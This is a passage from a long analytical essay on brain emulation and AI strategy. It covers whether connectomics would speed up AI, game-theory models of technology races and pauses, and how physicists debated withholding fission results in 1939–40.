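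Machine learning is a more tempting shortcut. If researchers don't know how a group of cells works, they can train a program to fill the gap, rewarding it when the whole model behaves well. But many programs could do the job, and most of them would not do it the way a person's brain does. As the team fills more gaps this way, the model may become more capable, but there is less reason to trust it as a copy of a human being. It might behave like the original person for thirty seconds and then diverge as its artificial learning rules took effect.

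This is a good objection to training a model only for performance. It is weaker against the plan that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, which would test predictions against recordings and deliberate disturbances of the same animal's brain. A program that merely performs well could fail those tests. But nobody can run them on a whole human brain, where the gaps would be largest.

### Does it matter which part of the brain?

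The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts much of this argument but thinks it is too broad. His 2023 essay *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) argued for connectomics, and he has since defended it against opponents of emulation. He thinks a project's name matters less than which part of the brain it would explain.

Byrnes divides the brain roughly into a part that learns and a part that supplies innate drives. The part that learns is the cortex, the folded outer layer, which uses much the same learning method throughout. Knowledge of this method is dangerous because anyone who worked it out could run something similar on a computer. The drives come from deeper regions, where a few thousand small groups of cells do specialised jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. If people can be kind because of these drives, understanding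 them might help engineers build AI that is kind too.

He then argues that a connectome would help far more with the drives than with the learning. Scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and because its structure repeats, a small sample reveals most of what a complete map would. A map also captures the brain at a single moment, so it shows what an animal has learned but little about how it learned. The deeper regions don't repeat like the cortex. Specialists characterise about ten of their cell groups a year, so 3,000 groups would take three centuries at that pace. With a map of the whole brain, they could see which groups to study first.

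Byrnes also thinks people worry too much about emulation without understanding. A computer that simulated every transistor in a chip would be too slow to run Pong, the simple 1972 video game, at normal speed, but someone who understands the game's logic can run it on almost anything. He concludes that the danger comes from understanding how the cortex learns, which a huge brain scan wouldn't provide by itself.

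Opponents reply that a map of the whole brain includes the cortex, so publishing one would make a partial emulation easier to build, whatever its makers intended. They also distrust the judgement behind such exceptions, because researchers have often said that a project would speed up AI only a little and make it much safer, and in their view the results have been bad. Byrnes answers that a poor record is a reason to examine each case sceptically but not to stop examining cases.

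On connectomics, Byrnes has the more specific argument because he identifies what a map would add and who would benefit. But his argument depends on a disputed view of the brain, and on the claim that existing studies have already revealed most of what researchers could learn about the cortex from a map. If the slow changes in cortical cells leave visible traces in the wiring, a complete map could be more useful to AI developers than he expects.

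The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Byrnes's default guess is that a project to emulate a whole human would do more harm than good. His opponents grant that a connectome alone would not be an emulation, and they are unsure whether it would help AI developers at all. Both sides also want more time before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work. They disagree about how much of that time to risk. Someone who thinks alignment research has little chance of success will not give up even a few months for it, whereas Byrnes expects AGI to arrive sooner or later and wants the slow research to begin now.

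### Three routes and their order

Bostrom described the problem of partial results more than a decade earlier, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He applied the idea of technology coupling, the tendency of one technology to bring another soon after, to brain research. A government might support whole brain emulation because it prefers a copied human to an alien machine, and end up with neuromorphic AI because the same research made that possible first. Bostrom thought this would be the worst outcome, since neuromorphic AI might have the power of a brain but lack both a person's values and a design its makers understood.

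In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence and the Importance of Nanoscale Neural Probes* (2017), Daniel Eth compared three routes to AGI: building it from scratch, basing it loosely on the brain, and emulating a particular person. He agreed with Bostrom that the loosely brain-based route was the least safe. Such a system would be messier than one built from scratch, so engineers would find it harder to give it the values they chose, and it would lack human safeguards such as compassion.

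Eth preferred emulation to come before neuromorphic AI. People would probably go on to build more powerful AI from scratch, but he thought fast-thinking emulations would do this more safely than ordinary humans. He favoured very small probes that could record what happens inside nerve cells, because he expected emulation to need that detail more than neuromorphic AI would.

The probes show that it is hard to advance only one technology. Better recordings would help a team that wants to copy a person, but they would also help a team that wants only the brain's learning method, and the second team needs less data. Eth's preference for emulation also depends on emulations running fast. djbinder estimates that one emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 of the H100 chips that companies use for AI and would run at no more than about five times human speed. It would cost roughly $40,000 an hour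 to run, and each hour of its thought would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior human expert's.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg asked whether researchers should share the technology. They judged open development safer if owners can keep their computers secure, but possibly more dangerous if hackers can always break in, because thieves could run emulations on stolen computers. They leaned tentatively towards open research. They also thought emulation would be safer if it came early, while computers were still slow enough to make its effects gradual.

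The case for openness is strongest for finished emulations, where the fear is that only one government or company would have them. Openness has a drawback with partial emulations, because an open project would give every AI developer each useful fragment as soon as it existed. A secret project might avoid that for a while, but it would create the concentration of power that openness is meant to prevent.

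### Does AI still need the brain?

Brain research may come too late to make much difference to AI. De Garis argued that engineers lacked knowledge of the brain's circuits rather than computing power, but machine learning has since advanced very fast without detailed brain data. If AI developers can reach AGI on their present course, a partial brain emulation would be of little use to them.

The history of deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, supports this view. The original idea of an artificial neural network came from biology. But djbinder reviewed the major innovations and estimated, generously, that neuroscience had contributed to 20% of them over the whole history, about 5% over the past fifteen years and almost none over the past five. In some famous cases where the two fields overlap, the engineering came first. For example, engineers developed temporal-difference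 learning, in which a program learns from errors in its own predictions, nearly a decade before neuroscientists found dopamine cells behaving in a similar way.

From this, djbinder estimates how much a $100 million investment in emulation would speed up AI. Neuroscience contributes perhaps 3% of AI progress, and $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience:

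0.03 × 0.07 ≈ 0.002 years,

or a little under a day. The range runs from a few hours to four days. The calculation comes from an appendix, and in a note to readers of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder explains that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the 3% is a guess. Djbinder's own most likely value is zero.

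An average like this can hide a small chance of a large effect. Djbinder also considers a 20% chance per decade that brain research reveals an insight worth five years of AI progress, which would raise the 3% to 10%. The result applies to one investment, so the combined effect of many is larger, as with the thirty groups in the five-component model. At 3%, all the relevant neuroscience together would bring AI forward by about eleven days per year, and at 10% by about five weeks.

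Timing also weakens the hopeful side of the argument. Djbinder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, well before Schons's date for a human emulation. Even with help from a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work, the emulation would probably take another year or so. This is because nerve cells need one to three months to mature in a dish, and researchers would want to test the method on mice before destroying a human brain. So the benefit at the far end of the 95% is unlikely to arrive in time, while the harm in the middle could come sooner.

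Opponents of emulation have another answer to people who want it but dismiss the danger. If an emulated human would have abilities that AI companies can't produce, a partial emulation might give those companies some of them. If the companies already have everything they need, emulation has no special ability to offer. A defender can reply that they want emulation for its human values rather than its abilities. But djbinder points out that language models have already absorbed a great deal about human values from human writing, and that researchers can study living people without killing them.

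Brain research would matter more if machine learning stalled, or if governments agreed to stop the largest training runs. Djbinder thinks the case for emulation is strongest under such a moratorium, but estimates only a 1% chance that one will happen and that emulations will be useful under it. A moratorium would also make partial emulations more dangerous, because a better learning method might let somebody reach a forbidden result with fewer computers, and regulators would find a small theoretical project much harder to spot than a data centre.

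Some investors are betting that AI developers can still learn from the brain. In June 2026, SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reported, citing Wired, that Flourish, which develops AI inspired by the human brain, had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. The amount raised is more than ten times what djbinder thinks the world spends on emulation in a year. Investors are often wrong, so the funding is poor evidence that the idea will work. But it weakens the premise that danger would come mainly from emulation projects, since a company that wants the brain's methods can look for them directly.

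Flourish says it aims to cut the cost of AI by narrowing the energy gap between computers and the brain. By its account, a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information. Brain research could therefore affect AI even if it never produces the first AGI. If a brain-like design needed a thirtieth of the electricity, many more companies and governments could afford to run powerful systems, and some could join the competition for the first time.

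## When does shared research turn into a race?

A government can badly want a technology and still have no reason to hurry, because nobody can tell it what to spend money on. Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that if the United States had put 40% of its GDP into the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a working atomic bomb by 1935. The basic science was too immature, and physicists hadn't yet divided the problem into engineering tasks, such as enriching uranium or shaping explosives, but by 1942 the route was much clearer.

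Levin and Maas call this later stage the *runway*. It begins when the remaining steps to a capability are clear enough that a *crash programme* (a large, urgent, centrally funded effort towards one technical goal) could shorten the wait. They were writing about AGI, but the idea applies to anything research might produce. In the five-component model, a field reaches the runway when somebody can list the missing components and say how to go about making them.

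### How a runway changes what states want

Whether money can shorten the wait depends on how easily people can divide the problem up and work on the parts at the same time, which Levin and Maas call its "surface area". Brain emulation involves some work that is easy to divide and some that isn't. A rich government could speed up the scanning by buying more microscopes, but it is much less clear what it could buy to find out how the brain learns.

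Crash programmes are far more expensive than ordinary big science. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of American GDP. Levin and Maas calculate that the same share of the 2020 economy would be about $80 billion a year. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build. Several countries shared that cost, and none expected to lose global standing if someone else found a new particle first.

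Before the runway, states have little reason to restrict open research. The reward for breaking away from international cooperation is distant and uncertain, and cooperating is good for a country's reputation. According to Levin and Maas, this lasts only while each state believes that no amount of money would get it to AGI. Once a government believes that enough money would, it might start a crash programme, restrict exports and immigration, and stop its scientists from publishing.

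The research stream makes this worse because its results are public. A government that learns from published papers that a crash programme could work has to assume that its rival has read them too. Levin and Maas expect it to reason that "if we can sprint to AGI, so can the other side", and to start at once, even if it isn't sure that a runway exists. States that never wanted the technology for aggressive purposes could end up in all-out competition, which could end the open research that led to it.

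The argument explains why the change could be sudden, but not why it must be. Government advisers disagree, and a runway might become apparent over ten years rather than in one meeting. It might also never appear. Levin and Maas allow that the last step to AGI could be a single discovery that takes few resources, in which case a crash programme would not help. They think this would be surprising, because the most comparable projects, from the atomic bomb to the Human Genome Project, all needed large-scale engineering. But they chose their comparisons from large engineering projects, so we should expect all of them to have needed it.

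A government can also start too early. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA, the American military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on a programme aimed at what people would now call AGI. Levin and Maas say DARPA misjudged how close the goal was. They add that even if nine out of ten crash programmes were premature, the tenth would justify taking the possibility seriously.

### Signs of a runway

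Levin and Maas propose six signs that a field is getting close:

- Researchers agree on a list of smaller problems that would together complete the capability.
- They can estimate how much progress a given amount of money, data or computing power will buy.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights.
- There are several ways around each obstacle, and different teams can try them at the same time.
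- Tests give quick results, so teams can correct their mistakes quickly.
- Laboratories and governments behave differently. A laboratory might suddenly seek and attract far more funding, or a government might abruptly become more nationalistic about research.

Brain emulation seems to show some of these signs but not others. Researchers can name most of the smaller problems, and mapping depends increasingly on equipment. But feedback is slow, and cost estimates remain very uncertain.

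The last sign is the easiest for outsiders to observe but also the easiest to misread, since investors can be enthusiastic about an idea that doesn't work. Levin and Maas concluded in 2020 that AI had probably not reached its runway, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. They also thought an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be beyond the private sector. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, cites a projection of $200 billion a year in private AI investment. Although this doesn't prove that AI has reached its runway, a lack of money is no longer a reason to doubt it.

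Governments can watch for these signs too. If one state hires hundreds of specialists for reasons unrelated to a crash programme, its rival may still conclude that one has begun and start its own.

### How competition reduces safety

A runway might make states hurry. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of how much danger this hurry creates. They designed it for AI, but say it also fits other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

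In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of hostility, which the paper calls "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

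In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

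se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. If μ is at least *en*, cutting corners isn't worthwhile, so every team chooses complete safety.

The calculation changes when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks to catch up and strong ones have less need to. If all capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader lowers its safety just far enough that the second team can't gain by cutting corners to overtake it. Its safety level is then the gap divided by *e*, the level of hostility between teams. With hostility at its maximum of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader would accept a 70% risk of disaster.

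| What teams know | Chance of disaster when capability matters less | Chance of disaster when capability matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

With μ set at 2, so that differences in capability can outweigh differences in safety, the formulas give these results:

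| Teams and hostility | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With capability's importance at μ = 4 and hostility at *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

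More surprisingly, knowledge adds danger in the model. Armstrong and colleagues say their case of complete ignorance resembled AI research in 2013, because teams knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would work. Teams would learn both from a runway. If two very hostile teams with μ at 2 learned how capable they both were, the risk in the model would rise from zero to 42%, even though neither team had become more hostile or reckless.

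So the shared measures of progress that Levin and Maas want could do harm. They considered this danger, but decided it was better for everyone to ask openly how close AGI was than for governments to guess in secret. The model doesn't show whether they were right, because guessing in secret may be worse than the peaceful ignorance in its first column. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also found that information about rivals can reduce competition as well as increase it, since states that discover they are far apart compete less. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

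The size of the gap also matters in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Sharing research can therefore hold off a race as well as start one, provided that the leader chooses what to share.

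The percentages in the tables are not forecasts, because nobody knows μ for any real technology. Real precautions also don't always slow a team down. A team that tests its product carefully may finish sooner because it has fewer faults to repair. The more important limitation is that the teams can't decline to race, since even a team that chooses complete safety is still trying to build the AI.

### An illustration with two states

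Suppose instead that two states can each race or hold back, with these invented payoffs: 100 for winning, −50 for losing to the rival, 0 for mutual restraint and −1000 for a catastrophe. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

First, suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 2% with one racer and 5% with two. If only one state races, the results are:

- For the racer: 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × (−1000) = 78
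- For the state that holds back: 0.98 × (−50) + 0.02 × (−1000) = −69

If both race, each wins half the time, so the average prize without a catastrophe is 25:

0.95 × 25 + 0.05 × (−1000) = −26.25.

Racing is better for each state whether its rival holds back (78 against 0) or races (−26 against −69). Both states therefore race and end up at about −26, when they could both have had 0 by holding back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side's best choice, whatever the other does, leaves both worse off.

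Now raise the risks to 15% with one racer and 20% with two:

- For a lone racer: 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (−1000) = −65
- For the state that holds back: 0.85 × (−50) + 0.15 × (−1000) = −192.5
- For each of two racers: 0.80 × 25 + 0.20 × (−1000) = −180

A state's best choice now depends on what it expects its rival to do. It does better to hold back if it expects restraint (0 rather than −65) and to race if it expects a race (−180 rather than −192.5). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt.

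Finally, leave the risk with one racer at 15% but raise it to 25% with two. Two racers now get

0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × (−1000) = −231.25

each. A state should hold back even if its rival races, because −192.5 is better than −231.25.

| Risk with one racer, with two | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5% | 78 | −69 | −26 | Race |
| 15%, 20% | −65 | −192.5 | −180 | Do what the rival does |
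| 15%, 25% | −65 | −192.5 | −231 | Hold back |

The game changes when racing alone stops being attractive. With these numbers, that happens at a risk of 100/1100, or about 9%. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes the same calculation for AI. The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't affect the threshold, because a state that races alone can't lose.

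The second dividing line depends on how much danger an extra racer adds. If one racer creates a 15% risk of catastrophe, a second must raise that risk above about 21% for holding back to always be best. If the second adds no risk, a state that expects its rival to race should always race too, because catastrophe is equally likely either way and racing gives it a chance to win.

### The Manhattan Trap

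Recent arguments about AI are largely about which row of the table applies. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The other is that states are rational, know about this advantage and put their own survival first. They argue that these beliefs together make racing a bad idea, though they don't defend either one.

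Their first reason is the risk of war, since a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack the leading state's data centres before that state finishes. Protecting the research from spies gives the other state more reason to attack, but without that protection it can steal the research and keep up.

Their second reason is loss of control. An advantage would be decisive only if the technology improved too fast for others to catch up, and that speed would also leave little time to learn how to control it. The third is that whoever controlled such a system could dominate their own country too, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

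Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and holding back alone 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too. They infer that an agreement could work even with inspections that are far from perfect.

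That inference depends on how bad it is to be left behind. In the middle row of the illustration, a state needs only about 16% confidence in its rival's restraint. But Katzke and Futerman also assume that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, at −1000 rather than −50, the confidence needed rises to about 87%. The situation would still be a trust dilemma, but inspections would have to be very good. A higher risk of war between two racers would lower the required confidence.

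They themselves give an example of a rational state that races. In it, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%, but thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead.

The paper is a convincing reply to someone who accepts the military advantage and ignores the danger. It is less useful for predicting what governments will do, because a government could easily believe in that advantage without reaching Katzke and Futerman's conclusions about the risks. Such a government would think it was in the top row.

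### Thresholds for a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a catastrophe must be before a pause serves a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. The winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage.

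Two more quantities affect who wins. σ is the technological uncertainty, and *L* is the chance that a state would lose if both paused. A state prefers to pause alongside a rival that pauses if

C > (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1,

and prefers to pause even if the rival races if

C > (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1.

For two equally capable states (*L* = 0.5), these formulas give the following thresholds:

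| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, both states race, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the two thresholds is Trust, where each state should do what the other does, and above the second is Safe Harmony, where both pause. More uncertainty makes a pause easier because neither side can be confident that a sprint would succeed. A runway would reduce that uncertainty and raise both thresholds.

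They also describe a fourth situation, Subversion, which requires unequal states. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both paused (with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1), it should pause whatever the laggard does once *C* is above about 1.4. The laggard should keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the laggard races, which gives the laggard its best chance of winning.

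The model's assumptions favor pausing, because when both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence in the end, with no risk. If a pause instead meant that nobody ever built it, and this was worth 0 to both, a state facing a 15% risk and a winner-takes-all prize would prefer mutual restraint only if *C* was above 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, which is more than three times the 1.6 in the table.

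Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, which rules out a permanent ban. Each country decides only whether to accelerate by giving less priority to safety. They find that countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. If the risk is larger, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Supporters of a ban and supporters of racing may therefore agree about the danger but disagree about whether it is possible to avoid building AGI. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), suggests that risks that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

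None of the first three models covers disagreement between the two states about the risk. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are well informed, Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same perceptions, and Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as an objective fact. Yet Roussel and colleagues also argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people perceive the harm as greater. Their evidence, which includes open letters by scientists, opinion polls and new government safety institutes, suggests growing concern. But founding an institute is a much smaller commitment than giving up a race, and polls of Americans are weak evidence of what the Chinese government believes.

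Disagreement about the risks can be enough to start a race. Suppose one state believes the risks are those in the top row of the illustration and the other believes they are those in the middle row. The confident state will race whatever its rival does. The worried state would prefer mutual restraint, but it will race too if it knows its rival will. The more optimistic state therefore determines the outcome for both, as in the unilateralist's curse.

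### Most technologies aren't races

All these models assume that being first is very valuable. Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that it usually isn't. Thomas Edison perhaps won the electricity race, but winning only made him rich. It didn't change the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has electricity. Alexander says much the same about cars and computers.

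Alexander thinks nuclear weapons were different because they are "a binary technology", which a country either has or lacks. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly worse planes, but when it invented nuclear weapons, they had only ordinary bombs. Writing before GPT-5 existed, he expected AI to be more like the bomber, so a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI rather than none. He makes an exception for an AI that improved itself so quickly that a six-month lead became overwhelming. He thinks nobody would then have time to make it safe, so people who believe in such a race should worry more about safety than about China.

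One reader disagreed with Astral Codex Ten, replying that the American advantage in cars lasted from about 1900 until the 1960s or 1970s, a period that included two world wars, and that the Germans had more horses than trucks in the second. Others answered that Germany had less industry and less oil, so an early lead in car design might not have helped it much. They have the better explanation, but the first reader was right that an advantage doesn't have to be permanent to matter, since a lead of a few years may be worth far more in a war than in peacetime.

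Alexander's objection is a good reason not to call every competition a race, and for governments not to join one. But they may still join if they misjudge what they would gain by winning.

### Four questions for identifying a race

Together, the objection and the models suggest four questions.

1. Is there a lasting prize for being first? The lead has to last long enough for the winner to do something with it that the loser can't undo. A patent qualifies, and so does a weapon without a defence.
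2. Is there a real rival? Somebody else must want the same thing and be able to get it soon. A distant competitor gives the leader time to be careful.
3. Is there a visible path? Without one, extra money buys little time. This is the question about the runway.
4. Does hurrying cost safety? If the fastest method is also the safest, a race may waste money but does little other harm.

The first three questions test whether anyone has a reason to race, and the fourth tests whether the public should be worried. Two drug companies with nearly the same molecule have a reason to race, because each has a prize, a rival and a path to the prize. Whether their race is dangerous depends on whether a regulator would notice a skipped trial. The American and European brain projects of 2013 don't meet the second condition, having a rival, because they soon became partners.

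A government's answers to these questions may be wrong. They are still better than the correct answers for predicting whether it will race, even if its rival is imaginary, but somebody has to check them to decide whether it should race.

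## Were the Manhattan Project and Apollo really races?

In 1932, thirteen years before the United States had an atomic bomb, nuclear physics would have failed every part of the four-question test. Physicists just wanted to know what the centre of an atom was made of. Nobody could name a prize, a rival or a path, and hurrying would only have spoiled the experiments.

### From the neutron to the bomb

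In 1932, James Chadwick, a physicist at Cambridge University, was trying to explain a strange radiation from beryllium. He found that it consisted of particles with no electric charge, called neutrons. The nucleus of an atom doesn't repel them, so they were an excellent tool for exploring it.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard left Berlin by train in March 1933 and read the next day that Nazi guards had begun to search the passengers, according to The New York Review of Books. Later that year, in England, he realised that if an atom released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the process would spread by itself and give off enormous energy in a *chain reaction*. The historian Spencer Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, because it might lead to extremely powerful bombs. Leading British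 physicists thought his scheme couldn't work, and they were right about the elements he was considering. Nobody found a reaction that could power such a bomb until about five years after he had the idea.

Meanwhile, in Rome, Enrico Fermi was firing neutrons at one element after another to see which became radioactive. When he reached uranium in 1934, he believed he had made new, heavier elements. He had probably also split some uranium atoms, but almost no one, including Fermi, suspected it.

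In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were still working on the uranium puzzle in Berlin. They expected to find radium among the products, but found something that behaved like barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. *Bringing the news of fission to America* (Stuewer, 1985) describes how Hahn wrote for help to Lise Meitner, a physicist and longtime colleague who had fled Germany that summer. On a walk in Sweden, Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that a uranium nucleus could split in two and release a great deal of energy. Frisch called this fission, a biologist's word for the division of bacteria. He and Meitner were trying to explain a chemist's odd result and had no weapon in mind.

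The Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought the news across the Atlantic. He had promised Frisch to say nothing until the explanation was on its way into print, so that nobody else could take the credit. But he didn't mention the promise to his travelling companion, Léon Rosenfeld, who told a Princeton physics club the news on the evening their ship docked.

Physicists quickly thought of bombs. Fermi, who had just moved to Columbia University in New York, is said to have estimated the size of the hole that a kilogram of uranium would make in Manhattan. He soon decided that such an explosion would never happen, because fission probably released too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. In March 1939 groups in New York and Paris found that fission did release neutrons, and in April the French group estimated that it released between three and four each time (the actual average is about 2.5).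 Even so, most people who imagined a bomb thought it would need tons of natural uranium, which no aircraft could carry.

Frisch, by then in Britain, removed that objection with Rudolf Peierls, another émigré. They estimated how much uranium a bomb would need if its rare, easily split form, uranium-235, could be separated out, and the amount was small enough to be practical. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, told the British government that all the theoretical data were already in print, so Germany might well be building the same weapon. They argued that no shelter would protect people from it and that the best reply was a threat to use a similar bomb, so Britain should start at once, even if it never meant to attack anyone. Levin and Maas expect very close to the same reasoning from governments that notice a runway. Frisch and Peierls also thought it quite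 possible that nobody in Germany had had the idea, and asked the government to keep the memorandum secret for that reason.

Weart's partial list of the discoveries behind the bomb has nine entries from eight countries, and physicists published the first five. None of them would have looked like a weapon to a committee that reviewed it in isolation. But Szilard had the idea of a bomb near the beginning, before anyone had put the discoveries together, and he spent the next six years trying to persuade his colleagues to be careful.

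### The attempt to stop publication

When Szilard first approached Fermi about secrecy in early 1939, the answer was "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real until somebody showed otherwise.

On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group. He said that the Americans might agree to hold back their results, and that he would send a cable if they did. Weeks passed without a cable. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard and didn't mention secrecy. The French assumed that the idea had been dropped and published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

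German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. The Columbia physicists sent off their own papers the next day, but Szilard and his friend Edward Teller then argued for delay. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority. On 31 March the group proposed a scheme to Joliot. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals wouldn't print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Bohr joined although he doubted it would work.

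Joliot refused. Weart found several reasons in the recollections of his team:

- Joliot believed in open science and had little sympathy with secrecy.
- The proposal seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Neither Fermi nor Bohr had written to support it.
- The French thought others would publish anyway, and that losing the credit would cost them money for research on nuclear power.
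- An American news agency had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made their discovery, so the secret seemed to be out.
- They thought, like Bohr and Fermi, that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all.

The case looks like the unilateralist's curse, since one group's decision undid everyone else's restraint. But Joliot's team acted out of distrust, not just a misjudgment of the value of publishing. They didn't trust the others to keep quiet, so they argued that somebody else would publish anyway. They were wrong, since according to Weart the only other group in the world then doing a similar experiment was the Columbia group, which had offered to wait.

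On 22 April, Nature printed the French estimate of the number of neutrons. A British physicist who read it warned his government, and three scientists in Germany wrote to two ministries. Weart thinks the paper may also have helped start Soviet research. Joliot can't be said to have caused these programmes, because fission was public and any good laboratory could eventually have counted the neutrons. But the delay that Szilard wanted only had to last until September, when war broke out and scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission of their own accord.

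American physicists, whose country was still neutral, continued to publish. Szilard withheld a paper of his own in February 1940 and talked a graduate student into holding back a thesis. He then asked Fermi to suppress a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the measurement secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, eventually asked him to.

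This silence probably kept German scientists from building a working reactor. They measured carbon themselves, got it wrong, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart suggests that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That seems doubtful, since a working reactor would still have left Germany a long way from a bomb, and its leaders had other reasons for not attempting one.

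In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, another bomb material, because they hadn't noticed that their work was related to fission. Protests came from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee of scientists before printing them. Authors would get credit later, with the original date. Within weeks the committee had stopped every sensitive American paper on fission, without any government involvement.

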